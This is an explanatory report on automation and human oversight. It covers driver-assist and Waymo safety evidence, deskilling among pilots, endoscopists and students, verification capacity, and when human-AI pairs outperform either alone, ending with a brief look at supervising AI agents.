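A level 2 system could prevent crashes by staying in its lane and keeping a steady distance from the car ahead, or cause them by encouraging drivers to look away. A simple comparison of crashes per mile can be badly misleading about which effect is larger, because people use these systems mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer.

Suppose there is one crash per million miles on motorways and three on other roads, and partial automation changes neither rate. If drivers do 90% of their automated miles on motorways, the automated rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3, or 1.2. If they do 30% of their manual miles there, the manual rate is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3, or 2.4. The system appears to halve the crash rate even though it has prevented no crashes.

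A better approach is to compare similar cars with and without partial automation. The IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, did this for Nissan and BMW models and reported in 2024 that they had found little evidence of a safety benefit. Cars with partial automation usually also have automatic emergency braking and other crash-avoidance features, so it is hard to separate their effects. The studies could not rule out a small benefit or harm, and the systems they covered are now several years old.

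For now, convenience is a better reason than safety to buy a level 2 system. The safety case for emergency braking is simpler, because the driver has nothing extra to do and the system can brake when the driver is looking the wrong way.

### Cars with no driver to take over

Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's comparison with similar human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries and 95% fewer that caused serious injuries or worse.

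This is strong evidence that a car with no one supervising from the front seat can drive more safely than people do. It does not show that removing the supervisor made the car safer, because Waymo compared its cars with human drivers, not with the same cars under supervision. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, also points out that the software keeps changing, so part of the safety record comes from older versions.

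Removing the driver gets rid of the takeover problem, because nobody has to look up from a phone and understand the traffic in two seconds. But it also means no human can correct the software in an emergency.

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate freeway incident in San Francisco that month, a Waymo car tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. The company had offered these rides in five of its 13 areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Waymo had already paused freeway rides once that year after similar incidents, and its cars had kept entering construction zones despite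 its corrections.

Waymo said that the latest incidents caused no collisions or injuries. A count of injury crashes would therefore not include them, though a car that drives into a construction zone could kill a worker. The ban is compatible with the safety record because a driver can be better than average overall and still be dangerous in one situation. A fault in shared software can put many cars in that situation.

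A person at the wheel would probably have recognised the closure, so the incidents are some evidence for keeping a human monitor. But that person would have had to be watching at that moment, after hours when the car needed no help.

Waymo's remote staff can still help when a car has trouble, and Reimer objects to calling this autonomous driving because of the "human components behind the scenes". SAE International distinguishes a remote assistant, who gives a driverless car information or advice, from a remote driver, who operates it. An assistant might tell a stationary car which way to go round an obstruction, but the car does the steering and braking.

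Remote help suits problems that can wait. Someone who joins by video has to work out the scene from scratch, and cannot do much about a pedestrian two seconds ahead. If the car has to signal for help, remote help also fails when the car does not detect the problem, for example when it classifies a closed lane as open.

Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Their job is much like the Tempe operator's, and the automation conundrum suggests the work will get harder as the software improves.

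## Loss of skill when a machine does the work

The specialists who supervise automated cars learned to drive by hand. After some years of watching the car drive, they may be out of practice, and their replacements may have driven very little. Bainbridge expected both problems in 1983, and researchers have since looked for them among pilots, doctors and students.

Suppose a hospital brings in pumps that adjust their own dose, and a year later its nurses are worse at setting doses by hand. There are three possible reasons:

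- **Decay.** Nurses who used to do it well have lost some of the skill through lack of practice.
- **A skill never acquired.** Nurses who joined after the pumps arrived never properly learned.
- **Lower effort.** The nurses could do it as well as ever, but they have become used to the pump and take less care.

The hospital needs to know which explanation is correct. A refresher session would help if skills have decayed, would probably be too little for someone who never learned them, and would not address the problem if it is effort. Each explanation also requires a different test.

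| Explanation | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Decay | Test skilled people without the machine, randomly assign some of them to work with it for months, then test everyone without it again |
| Never acquired | Randomly assign beginners to learn with or without the machine, then test everyone without it |
| Lower effort | Give people a strong reason to try, or take the machine away for good. If they recover at once, with no practice, they still had the skill |

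Few employers would withhold a useful tool from half their staff for long, so Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, suggest giving it to every team but in a random order, and testing how well people perform without it as the rollout proceeds. Most of the evidence about professionals comes from weaker designs. A before-and-after comparison can show that people got worse, but not whether the cause was lost skill, less effort or a change in the work.

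### Airline pilots

A 1971 study by Mengelkoch and colleagues came close to isolating how skills decay without practice. The researchers trained people to fly by instruments, had them stop flying for four months, and tested them again. The trainees largely kept their ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls, but their memory for procedures and their sense of where the aircraft was had deteriorated significantly.

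Automation does much of an airline pilot's flying. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator, with and without various automated systems. Only two of the pilots ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. Even so, when the pilots flew the arrival that way, they strayed from only one of 48 assigned courses. They missed 7 of 48 assigned speeds, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot, but the difference was not significant.

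The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer, using radio beacons and a paper chart.

| Task | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Flying to a beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Setting the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Identifying the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Flying the correct heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |

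Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error of this kind. Nearly all the pilots could still work the beacon equipment, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next, tasks the computer normally does for them.

The pilots also had trouble diagnosing faults. Casner and colleagues switched off the cockpit's fault warnings and made one altimeter lag. All 16 pilots said that something was wrong, but five did not check the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their altitude. When every airspeed reading in the cockpit was false, 15 of the 16 flew on until the stall warning activated.

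These results fit the 1971 study, but they do not measure how much skill the pilots had lost, because Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for them and no comparison group that flew without automation. All 16 pilots said they had trained a good deal with beacons early on and had not practised since, so decay is the most likely explanation for the navigation errors. The experimenters also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about, and those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who follow along while the computer navigates keep the skill, but inattention during the test itself could also explain the correlation.

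For *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach by hand, using only the basic instruments, and measured how far each one drifted from the ideal path. Long-haul pilots did worse than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience or the time since flight school did.

In an earlier experiment, *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues compared 27 long-haul captains, who had averaged 3.4 landings in the past month, with 30 short-haul first officers, who had averaged 16.6. The captains' typical deviation was more than twice the first officers'. Seven captains and two first officers went outside the limits for a licence test. But the captains were also 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft. The 2016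 study partly addressed this by including captains and first officers from both long-haul and short-haul fleets, and the type of fleet mattered most.

The two teams disagree less than it seems. Casner and colleagues counted an error only when a pilot was more than 10 knots or 300 feet off, or had drifted to the edge of the course indicator. A pilot can become noticeably less precise and still stay within those limits. Their pilots were also volunteers, who may be more confident flyers than average. Fine control seems to become less precise without practice, while pilots can fail completely at navigation and diagnosis. Automation only partly explains the long-haul pilots' problem, because a pilot who lands three times a month would be short of practice in any aircraft.

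### Doctors looking for polyps

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey in which 77% of US physicians said they worry about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspected growths on the screen, and the doctor decides what they are. This is close to enhancement, so any loss of skill here would mean that even the lowest level of automation can cause it.

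Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used past records from four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all highly experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

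The drop remained after the team adjusted for patients' age and sex, and it occurred in all four centres. But Budzyń and colleagues list several other possible causes. In January 2022 Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier and seen different patients. Detection rates also fell most in the centres where they had been highest, which could happen if those earlier rates had been unusually high by chance.

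Another result in the paper suggests that more than skill had changed. With the AI on, the centres found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% without it a few months earlier, though the difference was not significant. If the doctors had lost only their unaided skill, the rate with AI should have risen. Either something else, such as the mix of patients, lowered the rates both with and without AI, or the doctors were looking less carefully even with the AI on.

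Lost skill also does not explain the timing very well. These doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience and were still doing about half of their colonoscopies unaided, so it is hard to see how they could forget much in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without AI, which describes lower effort. Nobody recorded how long the doctors spent looking, which might have helped to settle the question.

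Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter under the same title, propose a more favourable reading, "skill reallocation". Doctors who can count on the software to spot growths may focus instead on exposing the whole bowel wall and judging what they find. That would do no harm while the AI is on, but would still leave them less able to spot growths without it. The Polish team replied that its study was meant to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

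Pedersen, Mori and colleagues did not find the effect in a larger trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026). They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

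| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last, but the trial does not rule out a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes both a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%. The less experienced doctors gained about 17 months of practice between those phases, and improvement from practice could have hidden a loss of skill from using AI.

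The trial also tested a different situation, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were switching between AI and no AI from day to day. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI altogether. If so, both studies could be right, and lower effort would explain the pattern better than a decline in skill. Pedersen and colleagues also counted only larger polyps, and doctors may be more likely to miss small ones.

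A three-year study in Japan found no decline either. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, had AI in half of the examination rooms at one centre. The doctors' detection rate in the rooms without AI held steady, and those who had started with high rates improved, though over three years they may have improved for other reasons. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the team says that studies of the question differ too much in length, population and method for firm conclusions. On the present evidence, it is reasonable to worry about doctors who alternate between working with and without AI, but nobody has shown that AI permanently damages an experienced doctor's skill.

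### Learning with AI

The evidence on skills that people never acquire is better, because researchers can randomly assign beginners to learn with or without a machine's help. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a study for Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to complete two tasks with a Python library that was new to them. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

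The programmers who had the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and the others averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill a person needs to check an AI's work. Those with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who had it write the code, or kept handing it their errors to fix, averaged below 40%. Those who asked it about concepts, or had it write code and then questioned it until they understood the result, averaged 65% or more, about the same as people who worked without it. However, the programmers chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions may have been better learners to begin with. Only a few people followed each approach, and the quiz came straight after the tasks,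 so it did not measure what they remembered later.

In *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested how the design of an AI tool affects learning. Nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a tutoring version that gave hints and held back the answer, or without AI. The chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor raised them by 127%. In the exam that followed, which was taken without AI, students who had used the chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while students who had used the tutor scored about the same as that group.

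The tutor avoided the harm, but its large benefit during practice disappeared in the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have drawn the wrong conclusion about both tools. AI tutors can do better. In *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (2025), a randomised trial with 194 Harvard physics students, Gregory Kestin and colleagues found that students learned about twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from a good interactive class.

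Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that people who learn a job with AI may never gain the knowledge they need to oversee the AI. The trials suggest this is a risk for learners who hand the work to AI, but none lasted long enough to show what happens over a career.

### Practice, simulators and days without AI

Practice is the obvious remedy for declining skills, and some industries already require it. Under the American rules described by Gan and Gan, a reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter, and anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. An airline pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in the past 90 days. The pilots' rule exercises the skills that decline least but provides little practice in navigation and diagnosis, which Casner and colleagues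 found to be much weaker. They think pilots could practise these on ordinary computer simulators.

Voluntary practice is less dependable. The FAA encouraged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly by hand more often, but three years later government auditors found that the agency could not determine how often they did. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that pilots avoid hand-flying because they fear setting off alerts in the systems that monitor flight data. An airline that wants its pilots to practise should not make them afraid to do so. Most of those surveyed also thought simulator training was not enough without practice on real flights, though that is only their opinion.

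Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods in which doctors work without the AI, in routine work or in simulation, and separate audits of their performance with and without it. Practising without AI on real patients can lead to missed adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. At that rate, if a clinic did 100 colonoscopies a year without AI for practice, doctors would miss every adenoma in about eight patients in whom they would have found at least one with AI. The true number may be much lower, since the experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from the AI. Simulation avoids these misses altogether, provided that the simulated cases are varied enough.

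No trial has yet shown that days without AI preserve a doctor's skill. If the problem is lower effort, extra practice might not help.

### Verification as something to maintain

Gan and Gan argue that an organisation should maintain its people's ability to catch errors without the usual automated check, which they call *verification capacity*. A plan for experienced staff to review the work if the software fails is of little use unless someone has tested whether they still can.

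They also explain why a sensible organisation might let the ability run down, even though this leaves it in serious trouble when the automated checker fails. The better the checker, the fewer extra errors a skilled person catches while it works, so there is less reason to pay for practice. In their simulation, replacing a weak checker with a strong one raises detection from 86.8% to 99.3% while the checker works. The organisation then stops routine practice, and when the checker first fails, people catch 21.5% of errors instead of 75.0%. The strong checker is still better on average, with 8.8% of errors missed overall compared with 15.0%. These percentages come from the model's assumptions, and nobody has measured them in a real organisation.

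Retraining people after the checker fails may be too late. Suppose staff need a skill level of *K* to work safely without it, they keep a share *q* of their skill from one month to the next, and new training takes *L* months to have any effect. If they get no useful practice in the meantime, they must start with at least

K / q^(L − 1).

If staff keep 90% of their skill each month and training takes four months, they need a starting skill of K / 0.9³, or about 1.37*K*, where *K* is the minimum required. Staff who started at *K* would be below standard by the second month.

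To measure the skill, Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors among sound cases and having people review them without the checker. The test has to count false alarms as well as catches, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. The standard measure is

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of sound cases rejected),

where *z* converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve. A reviewer who catches 50% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of sound cases has a d′ of about 1.65. So does one who catches 79% and wrongly rejects 20%. The second reviewer is more suspicious but no more skilled. Such tests need to be large. By Gan and Gan's calculation, 100 faulty and 100 sound cases would be too few to detect the decline that their model predicts over a single period.

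### Skills that nobody needs

People have let many skills go without regret, and they may not need to regret losing some of the skills in these studies. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open a patient's abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

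Chehade's example supports letting a skill go eventually, but in the years before the technology caught up, a patient with a serious complication still needed a surgeon who could operate the old way. People can safely drop a skill only when nobody will have to take over the task or check the machine's work. A hospital can keep a spare pump so that nobody has to take over when one fails. Removing the need for checking is harder, because two pumps of the same design can make the same mistake, and someone has to notice it.

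Gan and Gan accept that the necessary human reserve can be small or zero. A second, independent check may be good enough, or the work may be able to wait until the first check is running again. A clinic can postpone a routine colonoscopy for a week if its software is down, but a pilot with three false airspeed readings has to keep flying.

When a skill is needed only occasionally, not everyone has to keep it. A hospital might keep two surgeons in practice at open surgery and let the others specialise. That works if one of the two can always reach the operating theatre in time, and if the surgeon who calls them still knows enough to recognise that the operation is going wrong.

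## When a person and a machine together do better than either alone

A hospital pays to keep its doctors in practice partly because it expects them to catch the software's mistakes, but they can also add their own. Suppose doctors working alone diagnose 70% of a set of cases correctly, software alone diagnoses 85%, and doctors using the software diagnose 80%. The software has helped the doctors, but they would have been right more often if they had accepted all of its diagnoses.

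A person can do better with AI than without it even if the pair does no better than the AI alone. Researchers call it *complementarity*, or synergy, when the pair does better than either does alone. A hospital that is free to use the doctor, the software or both needs to know whether the two are complementary. If the law requires a doctor to make the diagnosis, the hospital only needs to know whether the software helps the doctor.

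### The 2024 meta-analysis

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. Effects are in standard deviations, and a positive number means the pair did better.

| Comparison | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
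|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for tasks that involve choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for tasks that involve creating something | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

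On average, a person and a machine together did much better than the person alone but somewhat worse than the better of the two alone. The gain in creative tasks, such as writing text or making images, was not statistically significant and came from only 34 of the 370 results, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions was significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often includes routine parts that a person can leave to the machine, whereas in most of the decision experiments the person and the machine each made the whole decision and the person then picked an answer.

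Whether a person and a machine did better together depended heavily on which of them was better alone. In one set of experiments, people and an AI tried to spot fake hotel reviews and to identify birds in photographs. The AI alone was right 73% of the time in both tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

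Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. That is plausible, but nobody tested it directly. Part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation. If the machine is right far more often than the person, the person should defer to the machine in most cases where they disagree.

Comparing the pair with whichever party did better alone is also slightly unfair to the pair, because researchers identify the better party only after seeing the scores, and a lucky score for either one raises the standard the pair has to beat. Results varied very widely between experiments, so the average of −0.23 is a poor guide to any particular tool.

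Most of these experiments used systems far weaker than today's. They also gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical study had a single session of about 30 trials with no practice, and researchers told participants the right answers in only ten of the 74 papers.

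This may explain why showing people the AI's reasoning made no difference on average in the meta-analysis. In studies that gave explanations without feedback, pairs did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. In studies that gave both, pairs did better by 0.30, although the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. People can hardly learn which explanations to believe without finding out which ones were wrong. But the 0.30 estimate comes from just 24 results, and no study randomly assigned people to receive feedback, which Berger and colleagues accept is the only way to establish the cause. Feedback may also be hard to provide on a hospital ward, where doctors often don't learn what happened to a patient.

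### Weighting two opinions

A pair can do worse than its better member even when each knows something useful. Suppose, for example, that a doctor and a program both estimate how much blood a patient has lost. Neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are independent. The doctor's error variance (the average squared error) is 4, and the program's is 1.

If the final estimate gives the program a weight *w* and the doctor the remaining 1 − *w*, its error variance is

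V = w² × 1 + (1 − w)² × 4.

The best weights are proportional to each party's *precision*, which is one divided by its variance. The program has a precision of 1 and the doctor 0.25, so the program should get 80% of the weight:

V = 0.64 × 1 + 0.04 × 4 = 0.80.

That is better than the program alone. A simple average of the two gives

V = 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.25,

which is worse than the program alone, though still much better than the doctor. This is the pattern in the meta-analysis.

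The pair beats the program only if the doctor gives the program more than 60% but less than 100% of the weight. If the doctor's variance is *r* times the program's, the lower limit is (r − 1) / (r + 1). If a new version of the program cut its variance to 0.1, *r* would be 40, and the doctor would have to give the program more than 95% of the weight. Even perfect weighting would then reduce the variance only from 0.1 to about 0.098. As the program improves, the doctor can add less to its accuracy and has to choose the weight more carefully.

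### Counting the same evidence twice

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one person in 1,000 has a disease. A doctor and a program each detect 70% of the people who have it and wrongly flag 1% of those who do not. If the doctor flags a patient, the patient has about a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If the program, using separate evidence, also flags the patient, the chance rises to 83%. In practice, the doctor's and the program's errors are rarely independent, because doctors and software often look at the same evidence.

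Suppose instead that the program reads the same X-ray as the doctor and merely reproduces the doctor's judgment. Its flag adds no information, so the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who mistakes the flag for an independent second opinion will believe the chance is 83%, and may start a dangerous treatment. Economists call this mistake *correlation neglect*.

Amin and colleagues built a model to find out when the mistake costs more than the machine's advice is worth. The person and the machine each average a set of clues drawn from a common pool. The *overlap*, *s*, is the share of the machine's clues that the person already has. The precisions of the person's and the machine's information are *h* and *m*, and *b* is the precision of what anyone would know beforehand, such as how common a disease is. The average squared errors are:

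- person alone: 1 / (b + h)
- machine alone: 1 / (b + m)
- person who ignores the overlap: 1 / T + 2sm / T², where T = b + h + m.

The last term is the penalty for overlap. The table shows what happens as the machine improves, with *b* and *h* set to 1 and the overlap set to 60%.

| Machine's precision | Person alone | Machine alone | Person ignoring overlap | Person weighing perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
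| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.444 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

A person who ignores the overlap does slightly worse with a weak machine's advice than alone. The advice helps once the machine's precision passes 0.4, and the pair beats both the person and the machine until precision reaches about 1.21. Above that, the machine does better alone. If the overlap is below 50%, even a weak machine helps. If it is above 75% in this example, the pair never beats both of its members.

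A person who weighs the advice perfectly always improves on the machine alone, as the last column shows. But at a precision of 1.5 the improvement is from 0.400 to 0.397, and a hospital might reasonably decide that this is not worth a doctor's time.

Amin and colleagues conclude that automation will eventually do best if machines keep improving and people get no better at using them. But training might teach doctors to discount repeated evidence, and a display could separate what the software has found from what the doctor already knows. The researchers also suggest training software to predict what people miss. Their model optimistically assumes that a person knows exactly how accurate the machine is and makes only one mistake. Real doctors also have to guess the machine's accuracy, and may be subject to automation bias. The model explains well how advice can do harm, but using it to set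 a threshold for a real hospital would require measuring how much the software's evidence overlaps with the doctors' there.

### Stronger models

The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses that people and AI systems made for more than 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people and AI were more accurate than doctors or AI systems alone, because the two made different kinds of mistakes. Adding a single AI model to a group of doctors, or a doctor to a group of models, also improved accuracy.

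This is good evidence that doctors still had knowledge the models lacked. It is weaker evidence about how well doctors do when they consult a model, because the study pooled diagnoses that the doctors and models had made separately. Berger and colleagues note that gains are well documented when a statistical method combines independent judgments, but much harder to predict when a person has to interpret the AI's output. A hospital could use a formula to combine the diagnoses, but its doctors would then have to accept the result.

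AI systems have also outperformed doctors in several direct comparisons. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises a study in *Science* in which OpenAI's o1, by then an old model, did better than physicians on a range of tasks, including real emergency cases. The summary recommends using such models for second opinions until researchers have tested them on new patients as they arrive.

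In October 2026 the same journal published Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO, a system that simulates a panel of doctors. The panel proposes diagnoses, chooses questions and tests, and weighs the cost of each test. The main trial used 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Both the system and the physicians started with a short summary of each case, and another program released further findings only when asked. This format is closer to a doctor's work than a quiz that supplies all the facts at once.

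According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the results were:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard published cases | 83% | 36%, with reference materials |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The lead is large, and it would be hard to argue that an unaided generalist is the safer choice for cases like these. But the physicians were generalists, and a hospital would normally send its hardest cases to a specialist or a team. A simulation also does not establish what would happen to patients (EconoTimes, *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, 2026). Microsoft has arranged a hospital study to find out more.

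The comparison also doesn't show whether a doctor using the system would do better than either alone, because it tested them only separately. The scores do allow a rough estimate of how often one would be right when the other is wrong, if we assume that their mistakes on the hard cases are independent. In 1,000 such cases, the doctor would be right and the system wrong in about 61 (0.36 × 0.17 × 1,000), and the system would be right and the doctor wrong in about 531 (0.83 × 0.64 × 1,000).

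A doctor who always knew whether to trust the system's diagnosis or their own would raise the total from 830 correct diagnoses to about 891. But even a doctor who corrected all 61 of the system's mistakes would make the pair worse than the system alone if they wrongly overruled it in more than 61 of the other 531 cases, or about one in nine. For the emergency cases, the limit would be about one in five. If the same cases are hard for both, as seems likely, the doctor can correct fewer mistakes, and even fewer wrong objections would make the pair worse than the system alone.

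### Tools built to automate

Some of the trouble may come from how designers build the tools. The economist David Autor and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, make this case in *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025), an essay for *The Atlantic*. They distinguish automation tools, such as dishwashers and automatic gearboxes, which replace the user's expertise, from collaboration tools, such as stethoscopes and chainsaws, which are useful only to someone with some expertise. They argue that a tool cannot do both for the same task at the same time, and that one built to automate a task but unable to do so is also a bad collaboration tool.

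Autor and Manyika's main example is a study of radiologists who used software that predicts diagnoses from chest X-rays. The software was better than two-thirds of the radiologists, but giving them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. They often overruled its confident predictions, and followed its uncertain ones when their own judgment was better. Autor and Manyika attribute this to the software's purpose. It was meant to read scans as a radiologist does, but it had no access to the patient's history and could not discuss a disagreement, so the radiologist could only accept or reject its answer.

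They contrast an airliner's autopilot with the head-up display, a transparent screen that shows the aircraft's path and speed in the pilot's line of sight. When an autopilot disengages, control passes to someone who may not have been flying, whereas a pilot whose display fails is already at the controls. They add that airlines have had fewer tail strikes and burst tyres when pilots land with these displays than when the aircraft lands itself. Crews don't choose between the two methods at random, though, so the weather on the day may explain part of the difference.

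Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, share Holmberg and colleagues' objection to "decision support" that presents finished conclusions. They add that much medical software makes separate predictions at fixed moments, although doctors manage a patient's progress over time. A recovering patient and a deteriorating one may have identical readings at noon. The software would then give both the same prediction, even if one is ready to go home and the other will soon need intensive care. A doctor who had followed both patients could easily correct this, but a display of each patient's trend would be more helpful than a prediction the doctor has to correct.

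The argument is convincing as advice to designers, but too sweeping as a rule. The bird-identification AI gave finished answers and was less accurate than the people it advised, so it failed as an automation tool, yet people using it did better than either alone. This seems to have worked because people could tell which answers to reject. There is also little direct evidence for the obvious alternative of having the person and the machine each do the parts they do best. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that divided a task this way in advance. The average gain in those experiments was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87.

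Autor and Manyika's case for collaboration depends on full automation being out of reach, so it does not apply to machines such as lifts. In August 2025 they expected full automation to remain out of reach for AI for most of the next decade. That forecast already looks doubtful for diagnosis from written cases, but it may hold for longer in work that involves examining patients, talking to them and deciding with them what to do.

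### What accuracy leaves out

An accuracy score usually counts every mistake equally, whether the software mistakes one mild infection for another or misses internal bleeding. Rare failures may also not show up in the score at all. If a system makes no dangerous mistakes in 304 cases, its true rate of dangerous mistakes could still be almost 1% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is roughly 3/304). At that rate, a hospital that treats 20,000 patients a year would have nearly 200 dangerous mistakes. A person who catches a few of these may be worth keeping even if they lower the average score, because the harm from one failure can outweigh many small gains.

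The score also applies only to cases like those in the test. Journals publish cases because they are unusual and were eventually solved. Most people who come to a hospital have something common, and a set of difficult cases doesn't measure how many needless tests a system would order for them. Some evaluations also use unrealistic timing. Sokol and colleagues describe models that use a laboratory result from the moment a nurse takes the sample, hours before a doctor would have it.

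A machine can give a correct final answer even when its reasoning is weak. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports a study in which leading models were accurate on the final diagnosis but worse at the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. A doctor who has to check the software needs that list to know what else to rule out.

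Responsibility is harder to measure, and few researchers have tried. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published up to October 2025, found that most reported benefits from combining people and AI. But the studies usually measured short-term performance on a task rather than what happened to patients, and they often discussed accountability and safety without testing either. Suppose a hospital keeps a doctor to sign off diagnoses from software that is right more often than the doctor is. A doctor who wrongly overrules the software will have trouble defending the decision, while one who agrees with a wrong diagnosis can point to the software's record. The doctor may therefore approve the software's diagnosis even in the few cases where their own evidence is better, which are the only cases where the doctor's review could improve the result.

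## People supervising AI agents

Someone who supervises an AI agent may have hundreds of decisions to check in an hour, whereas a doctor who signs off a diagnosis has one. An agent here means an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a program that runs code. There is no standard definition, and *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) notes that users are confused too. In one study it describes, people were unsure what an agent could do, and some misunderstood when they had to take over.

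Suppose a hospital manager asks an agent to move Thursday's clinic to Friday. The agent books a room and reports its choice, then drafts a letter to each of 40 patients and sends each one when the manager approves it. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the agent is at level 7 for the room and level 5 for the letters. After the third letter, the manager clicks "always allow", and the agent sends the other 37 without asking for approval. No single level describes this agent, and a profile with a level for each of the four stages would not describe it much better, because the levels changed partway through the letters.

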